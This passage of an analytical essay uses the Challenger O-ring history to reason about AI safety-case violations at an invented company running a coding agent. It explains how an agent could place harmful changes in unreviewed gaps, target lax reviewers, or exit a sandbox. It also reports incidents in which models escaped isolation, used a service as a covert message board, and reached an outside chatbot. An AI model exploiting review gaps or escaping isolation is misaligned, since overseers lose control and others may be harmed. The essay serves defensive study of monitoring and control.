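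Smart, Rawls and Schauer mostly discuss someone deciding whether to follow a rule, whereas a reviewer arrives later and knows how things turned out. Smart also discusses judging an act afterwards. He imagines promising a dying friend to give the friend's money to a jockey club, then secretly giving it to a hospital instead. Smart thinks this would be right, but that anyone who found out would be right to condemn it, because condemning broken promises has good effects of its own. A reviewer can likewise conclude that the forty changes hurt nobody and still record forty violations.

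### Challenger's joints

The second premise, that the property stayed secure, often rests only on a good outcome, which can be misleading. The type of joint used in the space shuttle's two booster rockets had survived 24 flights before one failed during Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with the second as a backup, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from them. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes what happened when it did:

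| Date of flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a first ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. | The top-level review before the next flight didn't mention it. |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded first rings in two joints. | NASA accepted that erosion might happen again. It expected at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test. |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past first rings and heated a second ring. | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable. |
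| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, a first ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. The second ring held but also eroded. | NASA made the problem a formal obstacle to launching, then waived it for every later flight. |

#### The backup that stopped counting

In 1980 NASA listed the joints between the shuttle's booster segments as "Criticality 1R". The 1 meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle, and the R meant that the joint had a backup, a second sealing ring. But according to the same entry, the backup might not work. As pressure rose inside the booster, the metal parts of the joint bent away from each other, and beyond about 40% of the maximum pressure nobody knew whether the second ring would seal if the first failed.

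Further tests in 1982 persuaded managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, that they couldn't rely on the second ring. In December they removed the R. The joint now depended on the first ring alone, so it no longer met NASA's requirement that such systems survive a failure. In March 1983, about a week before the next flight, NASA waived the requirement. Interviews with two NASA managers indicated that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, though the official who signed the waiver denied any connection.

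Many people went on counting the second ring as a backup. Glynn Lunney, who then managed the shuttle programme, told the Commission that he had approved the waiver assuming there would be a working backup most of the time. In February 1985, more than two years after NASA corrected the classification, the final review before a launch still accepted erosion partly because of "redundancy".

#### The safety factor of three

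The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, criticised how officials calculated their safety margin. After the cold launch of January 1985, they noted that gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, so they claimed a safety factor of three.

Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compares the erosion of the Shuttle's O-rings to a cracked beam in a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, in case the load is heavier or the materials weaker than they think. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all. The O-rings weren't supposed to erode either, so "Erosion was not something from which safety can be inferred."

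The size of the margin also depended on which figures were compared. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Commission that the margin was a factor of about two and a half, because a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, while the worst erosion in a joint between segments had been 0.053 inches. But in its flight reviews, NASA had compared the worst erosion it predicted, 0.090 inches, with the 0.095 inches that a ring had survived in an earlier test, which left a margin of about 5%.

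The damage to the nozzle joint on the April 1985 flight then exceeded the prediction. Mulloy attributed this to a ring that had been faulty from the start, and said a leak test at too low a pressure had missed the fault. This fault might have explained the damage to that joint, but Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that the failed prediction should also have cast doubt on the similar analysis for the joints between segments.

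#### What 24 successful flights showed

A run of successes is weak evidence when failures are fairly rare. If each shuttle launch had a one in ten chance of failing, there would still be about an 8% chance of 24 successes in a row. The calculation also assumes that the next launch will be like the previous ones, but Challenger's final launch was much colder, with the joint at about 31 degrees Fahrenheit compared with 53 on the coldest earlier flight.

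The night before the launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of the flights that had damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found heat damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but only three incidents in twenty flights at 66 or above. The joints had held on every earlier flight partly because the weather had been warmer. NASA had set no launch limit for the temperature of the joints themselves.

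Feynman found a similar problem in the shuttle's main engines. NASA originally approved a part for a certain running time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, so no engine had failed. Feynman allowed that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time, but the new limit removed the original safety factor of two and made a violation of the old requirement look like compliance.

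### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this pattern the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People see something that departs from what they expected, analyse it and judge it acceptable. It then becomes part of what they expect, so a slightly larger departure looks acceptable next time. Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol had mostly followed NASA's procedures, including those for waivers, and hadn't knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives.

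If Vaughan is right, excusing a harmless violation has a downside even when the excuse is correct, because the next team can use it as a precedent. A company that accepts forty unreviewed changes one week will find it harder to object to sixty the next.

A serious objection to her account, which the Commission's evidence supports, is that not everyone came to see erosion as normal. A Marshall engineer, Leon Ray, called the joint design unacceptable in 1977. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his management that a failure could kill people, and his colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint.

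Much of this information was lost as it moved up through NASA. After the cold launch in January 1985, an 18-page analysis that discussed temperature was cut to a single page that didn't mention it. The Commission found that the people who decided to launch Challenger didn't know about the recent history of O-ring problems. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission also found that Marshall's and Thiokol's own managers either knew how hazardous the joints were or ought to have known. An explanation based on a shared culture can make such failures by particular people look inevitable.

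The concept is also much easier to apply after an accident. Engineers often learn that something they once feared is harmless, and a company that never relaxed a rule would be ignoring its own experience. To tell learning from normalization, a reviewer can ask whether anyone understood the cause of the departure and set a limit in advance. NASA did predict a maximum depth of erosion, but it used a formula fitted to scattered data, and Feynman noted that erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising. When erosion in the nozzle joint exceeded the limit, NASA found an explanation and kept flying.

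### What a violation reveals about the process

Even if the rule had no other use and the property was secure throughout, the violation may be evidence that the company's way of preventing violations doesn't work. This matters a great deal if the same process also protects something more important.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) makes this argument about three incidents in which Anthropic accidentally graded its models' reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). In the first, involving Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have had unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training. A technical error later exposed a small amount of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning to grading. The third was the separate error that affected Claude Mythos Preview and two earlier models, in about 8% of episodes by Anthropic's first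 estimate.

Redwood Research thinks the main consequence so far is that people have slightly less reason to trust the reasoning of models that aren't very dangerous. It is more worried about what similar mistakes could do in future. For example, a developer could accidentally train a model on the tests used to measure its safety, or leave a small part of the model's activity unmonitored. Such errors may also become more common as AI systems take over more of the development work.

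Repeated errors are stronger evidence of a careless developer when a careful one would rarely make them. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of making this kind of error with each new model, and a careless one has a 60% chance. An outsider who is 80% confident that a developer is careful should lower that to 40% after one error, and to 10% after a second, unrelated one. These figures are illustrative, but the calculation doesn't depend on how much harm the errors did. Only independent errors count separately, so the single bug that affected three of Anthropic's models counts once.

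The errors are also stronger evidence of a poor process if they were easy to prevent. Redwood Research guesses that noticing the larger error should have taken a few person-hours, and setting up a fairly reliable check a couple of person-weeks. It suggests reading 100 random samples of what the grader receives. If 8% of samples contained the model's reasoning, those 100 would almost certainly include at least one. But the smaller error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, so the same audit would have had less than a 1% chance of including an example. Missing the smaller error is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic was careless.

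#### Replies to the process argument

In the comments on Redwood Research's post, one reader argued that the exposure shouldn't have affected the models, because the graders for those tasks only needed to check whether the model had completed them. Another replied that a grader might well penalise a stated intention to cheat. The reasoning did reach preference models in some cases, which supports the second reader. The first reader still called the error "sloppy", so the dispute was about whether it did harm, and the criticism of the process stood.

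A better reply is that the errors are weak evidence about Anthropic's other safeguards. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic didn't rely much on its models' reasoning in its case for safety, so protecting that reasoning wasn't a top priority. It thinks Anthropic tries harder with more important safeguards, and doesn't treat the incidents as typical. That is a fair limit on the argument, though Anthropic also left its biological-weapons filters off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, and those filters were a more central safeguard. A reviewer can be more specific by listing what else depends on the process that failed. For instance, if the same team and tools also keep safety tests out of the training data, the reviewer should next check whether any tests got in.

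Comparing companies by the number of violations they report is risky, because a company that looks harder will find more. In a post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. Once OpenAI had a way to detect this kind of error, it found the error in its own training too. Its record had looked clean partly because it lacked a detector.

### The cost of treating every violation as serious

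Investigating every violation as if someone had been hurt would also make people less safe, because investigators have limited time.

Suppose a reviewer receives 200 reports a week, of which two are serious. If she spends half an hour on each, she gets through 80 in a 40-hour week and on average reaches fewer than one of the two serious ones. If she instead spends five minutes sorting each report, she looks at all of them in about 17 hours, though she may misjudge some, and has 23 hours left for the most worrying.

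People who receive too many warnings may also stop taking them seriously, which is called alert fatigue. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler had seen the machine stop so often for harmless reasons that she pressed the key to proceed, and Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its monitors as false alarms. Neither case shows how many warnings are too many, so a company should measure this itself. It can mix known serious cases into the reports and record how often reviewers dismiss those cases as the number of reports grows.

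#### A test that damaged what it tested

Checking compliance can do harm. Before each shuttle flight, workers tested the boosters' O-rings for leaks by forcing air into the joints. At low pressure, putty in the joints could hide a ring that didn't seal, so NASA raised the pressure. But the air also blew holes in the putty, and during launch hot gas came through those holes and eroded the rings.

The Commission reports O-ring damage in the nozzle joints on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200. NASA had also switched to a different putty in 1983, so the pressure may not explain the whole increase, but witnesses from NASA and Thiokol accepted that the test could contribute to the erosion. The stricter test gave better evidence that a ring could seal, but made gas more likely to damage it.

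#### Closing problems on paper

Strict rules can also encourage people to deal with the record of a problem instead of the problem. In October 1985 Ebeling complained that Thiokol's O-ring team was producing more paperwork than engineering data. That December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although the team was still looking for a solution. He later told the Commission that he did it because he was asked to.

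Mulloy said that he and a colleague rejected the request. But on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, someone marked the problem as closed in Marshall's tracking system. As a result, the launch constraint NASA had imposed the previous July didn't come up in the flight's review. The constraint had become a formality after six waivers in a row, though it had looked like a strict response to a serious failure.

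#### Marking the rules that matter most

One way to avoid both kinds of mistake is to tell people in advance which requirements safety depends on. The Commission noted that the instructions for preparing a shuttle didn't show which parts were Criticality 1, and suggested that marking them would alert workers to take more care. An AI developer could mark its most critical safety rules in the same way, then investigate any breach of those rules immediately, log breaches of the other rules, and check the log for patterns.

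Such labels have to stay up to date. Long after NASA had changed the booster joints' classification from 1R to 1, several documents used at Thiokol and Marshall to track the erosion still listed them as 1R.

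## Deciding what to do about a violation in an AI safety case

Once a reviewer knows what a broken rule was for and what else secured the same property, the company has to stop the work that the rule protects, repair the safeguard, accept the violation and record why, or rewrite or retire the rule. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a similar range of options for new models. OpenAI's safety advisers can recommend approving a deployment, evaluating it further or strengthening its protections, and the company commits to reassessing the safeguards if new evidence emerges.

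### Three findings at an invented company

The company in this example is invented, and so are its figures. Its AI coding agent makes 40,000 changes a quarter to software that customers use. One in 10,000 is harmful, which makes four a quarter. An automated check examines every change and misses 5% of the harmful ones. An engineer then reviews each change and misses 20%. The check and the engineers miss changes independently, so the expected number of harmful releases is

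4 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.04 a quarter

or about one every six years. The company's safety case, which it wrote before anyone found a violation, allows 0.05 a quarter, or one every five years.

An audit of the last quarter finds three broken requirements:

- The company kept the agent's activity logs for 30 days instead of 90. A separate, tamper-proof archive holds all of them.
- The agent runs its code in a sandbox, a sealed environment that should have no route to the internet. A configuration error opened one for nine days, but a firewall outside the sandbox blocked the traffic.
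- Engineers skipped the review of 800 changes, which is 2% of the total.

#### The missing logs

The logging rule exists so that investigators can reconstruct what the agent did over the past 90 days. They can do that from the archive, so the rule was a proxy for that ability. The reviewer should still retrieve some records from the missing 60 days and compare them with the release system's own list of changes, because even a tamper-proof archive can be incomplete.

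The reviewer should also ask whether anything else reads the ordinary logs. Suppose a program searches the last 90 days of logs for attacks that the agent spreads over several changes. That program has had no logs older than 30 days to search, so the rule secures a second property that the archive doesn't.

If neither check turns up a problem, the company should accept the violation and rewrite the rule. Longer logs would add nothing, but deleting the rule would leave nobody responsible for the archive. The new rule should require an archive that covers 90 days and that the agent can't alter.

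#### The open route

The isolation rule was redundant if the firewall meets the five conditions for a substitute. Independence is the hardest condition to establish, as an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how OpenAI models got around their isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

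*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, explains that the models reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart also used the service as a message board, so it undermined their separation from each other as well as from the internet.

The invented company's firewall might let through a similar service. The reviewer should list everything the firewall allows, then have testers try to escape from a copy of the sandbox with the route open. Clean firewall logs from the nine days are weaker evidence, since the agent may never have tried to leave.

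If the testers fail, the agent can keep working while engineers close the route. The company shouldn't retire the isolation rule, because that would permanently leave the firewall as the only barrier.

### Random gaps and chosen gaps

The effect of the skipped reviews depends on whether the agent could tell which changes engineers would skip. If the skips are random, 2% of harmful changes face only the automated check, and the expected number of harmful releases is

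4 × 0.05 × (0.98 × 0.20 + 0.02) ≈ 0.043 a quarter

This is only 8% more than planned, and still within the limit of 0.05.

Now suppose the agent can tell which changes will go unreviewed, and puts all four harmful ones there. Only the automated check can stop them:

4 × 0.05 = 0.2 a quarter

The company would get the same figure if it abolished human review. More generally, if the agent places a share s of its harmful changes among the unreviewed ones, the expected number is 0.04 + 0.16s:

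| Share of harmful changes that go unreviewed | Harmful releases a quarter | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (random skips) | 0.043 | 6 years |
| 10% | 0.056 | 4½ years |
| 50% | 0.12 | 2 years |
| 100% (the agent chooses) | 0.2 | 15 months |

The company exceeds its limit if more than one in 16 harmful changes goes unreviewed. At four harmful changes a quarter, that limit is about one unreviewed change a year.

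Making the gap smaller doesn't help much if the agent can choose which changes are skipped. If engineers skipped only 40 changes a quarter instead of 800, random skips would add almost nothing to the risk, but the agent could still include all four harmful changes among those 40.

#### Why a control review uses the higher figure

The company can use 0.043 only if it assumes that the agent doesn't choose where to put its harmful changes. It can't assume that in a control argument, because an agent trying to cause harm would choose if it could. The company therefore has to use 0.2 unless it can show that the agent had no way to choose.

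Someone might object that the agent probably isn't trying to cause harm, and that the company should average the two figures, weighted by the chance that the agent would exploit the gap. If that chance is 1%, the average is about 0.045, which is within the limit. The average stays within the limit as long as the chance is below about 4%.

That calculation estimates how many harmful releases to expect overall, which is a different question. The control argument is there in case the company is wrong about the agent, but averaging makes it depend on the company being right. If the company wants to rely on the agent's good behaviour, it should put that in the safety case as a separate claim, with its own evidence.

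The worst case is higher than 0.2. That estimate assumes that an agent trying to cause harm would make no more than four harmful changes a quarter, and that the check would still catch 95% of them. A capable agent might make more harmful changes and get a larger share of them past the check.

#### Ruling out a choice

The best evidence is how the skips came about. If the release system picked changes at random after the agent had submitted them, and the agent couldn't read or influence the draw, it had no way to choose. If engineers skipped reviews on Friday afternoons, or skipped changes below a certain size, the agent could have learned the pattern, even though the skips may have looked random to an auditor.

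The automated check's records can also help show whether the agent chose which changes skipped engineers' review. The check blocks nearly four harmful changes a quarter. If the skips were random, only about 1 in 50 of those changes would have skipped review. Two or more out of four would skip it by chance only about once in 430 quarters, so finding that many would strongly suggest that the agent was choosing. Finding none wouldn't rule this out, because the agent may not have used the gap yet.

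Whatever the cause, engineers should now read the 800 changes, which will take 400 hours at half an hour each. If they miss 20% of harmful changes, the expected number left in the software falls from 0.2 to 0.04, although customers may already have been using harmful code for weeks.

An agent can also exploit differences between reviewers that break no rule. Suppose half of the engineers miss 10% of harmful changes and the other half miss 30%. The average is still 20%, but an agent that could direct its harmful changes to the less careful half would get 0.06 harmful changes released per quarter, which exceeds the limit even if every review were completed. Assigning reviewers at random after the agent submits a change would prevent this.

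### Records that a reviewer needs

To find out whether the agent chose to commit the violation, investigators need records that companies rarely make public. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). The paper separates what a company should include in an incident report from what it should keep and give investigators on request.

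Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors include the agent's training, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are failures in how it interprets information, makes decisions or carries them out. To test these explanations, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. For the skipped reviews, the records would serve these purposes:

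| Question | Records |
|---|---|
| Could the agent tell which changes would go unreviewed? | Its permissions, and everything its tools returned to it |
| Did it act on that information? | Its instructions, chain of thought and actions, in order |
| Would it do the same again? | The same model, system prompt and scaffolding, so that investigators can rerun the task |

The rerun requires exact versions because small changes can interact. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI later suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem.

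The hypothetical company no longer has ordinary logs for the first two months of the quarter, so this investigation depends on the archive. If the archive contains the agent's actions but not its chain of thought, the reviewer should reopen the finding about the logs, which had seemed the least serious of the three.

### Recording the decision

Companies often accept risks informally. *What Happens to the No?* (Arvidsson, 2026) describes organisations that do it in hallway conversations and in comment threads that vanish when a project closes. When something breaks, people have to reconstruct from memory who knew what. Arvidsson recommends copying aviation's minimum equipment list, which specifies what an aircraft may fly without. An airline can't dismiss a broken instrument on its own judgment, because the list sets explicit conditions, and each exception has a named owner and an expiry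 date.

At the invented company, the record should also state what would reopen each decision:

| Finding | Decision | Evidence needed | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs kept for 30 days | Accept, and rewrite the rule to require the archive | Complete sample records from the missing 60 days, including the chain of thought | The archive loses records, or another safeguard turns out to need the ordinary logs |
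| Route open for nine days | Repair within two weeks, and accept the risk until then | Firewall logs for the nine days, and a failed attempt to get out with the route open | A fault or new exception in the firewall |
| Reviews skipped on 2% of changes | Stop releasing unreviewed changes, and repair the review step | The cause of the skips, a reading of all 800 changes, and a test in which the release system blocks planted unreviewed changes | Another unreviewed release, or a sign that the agent can predict who will review a change |

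An expiry date is useful only if the company decides in advance what happens when it passes. If nobody has closed the sandbox's route after two weeks, the agent should stop running code until somebody does. Otherwise a temporary exception can become permanent because everyone is busy.

### Deciding before the answer is known

The company may need weeks to learn whether the agent could predict the skips, but it has to decide today whether the agent can keep releasing code. If the reviewer has to prove that the agent could predict them, the company will use 0.043 until she does. If the team that runs the agent has to prove that it couldn't, the company will use 0.2. Neither side can prove much in the first week, so the decision depends largely on who has the burden of proof.

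*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes developers responsible for explaining why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The same responsibility can apply after a violation, because the violation may have invalidated part of that explanation. The developers also have the logs and know how the agent works, so they can usually determine faster than anyone else whether the explanation still holds.

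The team must be able to meet the burden of proof. Nobody can prove that an agent could not possibly detect a gap, so a company that required such proof would never restart anything. It can instead require something more specific, such as evidence that the agent had no access to the review schedule.

#### A time limit on doubt

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes monitors that send a highest-priority alert when a model has probably violated a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule makes sense when a needless pause wastes some computing time and a missed break-in could harm other companies.

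An incident the following month shows how much the wording of such a rule matters. On 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. If this was a highest-priority alert, the agent ran for much longer than the August rule was meant to allow.

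Later that month OpenAI proposed that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule probably wouldn't have stopped this job, because somebody was already looking at it. Pausing training if nobody resolves the alert in time gives more protection.

#### Interim limits

A company can often limit the dangerous part of the work instead of stopping all of it. After the July incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a narrower, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. In August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

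The hypothetical company can let its agent keep writing code but hold every change until an engineer has reviewed it. This adds about 62 reviews a week, or 31 hours of work. If the company instead keeps releasing unreviewed changes, and the agent is exploiting that gap, each week adds about a 1 in 80 chance of a harmful release. If such a release could delete customers' data, the extra reviews are a small burden by comparison.

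This limit works only if the release system can detect an unreviewed change. If reviews were skipped because the system wrongly recorded them as complete, it would let unreviewed changes through again. Until engineers know the cause, the company should stop all of the agent's releases.

### Who may stop the work

The people who skipped the reviews shouldn't decide whether skipping them mattered. One worried person should be able to stop the work, but several people should have to agree before it resumes.

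Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version, proposed that four groups should have to approve any risky deployment and that each should have a "big red button" for emergencies. It argued that this would have prevented the Challenger launch, where engineers could advise but had no veto. That may be too confident, since a veto helps only if the person who holds it knows about the problem, and the people who decided to launch didn't know the recent history of the O-rings.

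#### OpenAI's September guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines published on 28 September 2026, covers both the veto and the information behind it. It proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" because the abilities of new models are hard to predict.

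卜 describes a procedure for reviewing safety cases in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After a team writes its safety case, another team member writes a dissent that includes any flaws they find in the argument and an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run.

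Before anyone skipped a review, the writer of the dissent in the invented company might have asked whether the agent could see the review schedule. The training team would have had to answer in writing, and a later reviewer could have checked that answer against the records.

Under the guidelines, developers should also have plans to pause every affected run as soon as an issue found after approval, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. Doubt about the case is enough to require a pause, so the burden of proof stays with the developer. Auditors should have enough access to check the argument, and developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use.

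卜 adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. This matters for chosen gaps because a model that can tell a test from real work might also be able to tell reviewed work from unreviewed work. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also mentions keeping a record of every later use of a misaligned model's output, such as generating training data or grading other models. Without this record, a company that stops a model can't find and undo its influence on the next one.

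#### What OpenAI says is in force

In September OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice. Its later account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards it now uses. 日本時事新聞 reports the main ones:

- A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release to the public.
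- Frontier models train without internet access. If a monitor detects that one has reached the internet, the job stops automatically and the security team receives an alert.
- OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models generate in research and internal use.
- It investigates any failure of a safeguard, whether or not harm followed, and discloses it where possible and appropriate.
- The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

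The automatic stop would address the delay on 20 September, because nobody has to decide first. For other cases, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides, so the system can't make up for a slow decision.

#### Whether people will use these powers

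*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) proposes testing whether such arrangements are real by asking the company for a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. OpenAI has used a stop, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI also proposes to hold the senior leaders in charge of a training run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. That meets another of McKee's conditions, that the person in control should have something to lose by not acting. But if the same reviews reward finishing a run on time, the leaders will also have a reason not to act.

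McKee also wants companies to publish how long they take to build something and how long they take to check it. At half an hour a review, the invented company needs nearly 40 full-time engineers to check 40,000 changes a quarter. If the agent doubles its output and the company adds no engineers, the existing ones will start skipping reviews again, whatever the rule requires.

Written dissent depends on people feeling free to disagree. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their account is one side of a dispute, and it doesn't show that OpenAI punished anyone for a formal dissent. OpenAI could give outsiders better evidence by publishing how many dissents its staff have written, how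 many led to changes, and how often a leader has used the veto.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, has a more basic objection to using safety cases to decide when a company must halt. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers will therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to let the work continue, and Westover expects them to approve dangerous models. Westover prefers fixed limits for now, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research.

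The invented company avoids much of this problem because it knows its miss rates. A frontier developer has no comparable figure for how likely a model is to look for gaps, so deciding whether to continue after a violation depends more on judgment. The developer therefore has good reason to make as many decisions as possible in advance, with rules that block unreviewed changes or stop any job that reaches the internet. These rules cover only the failures that somebody foresaw, and people still have to judge when it is safe to start again.
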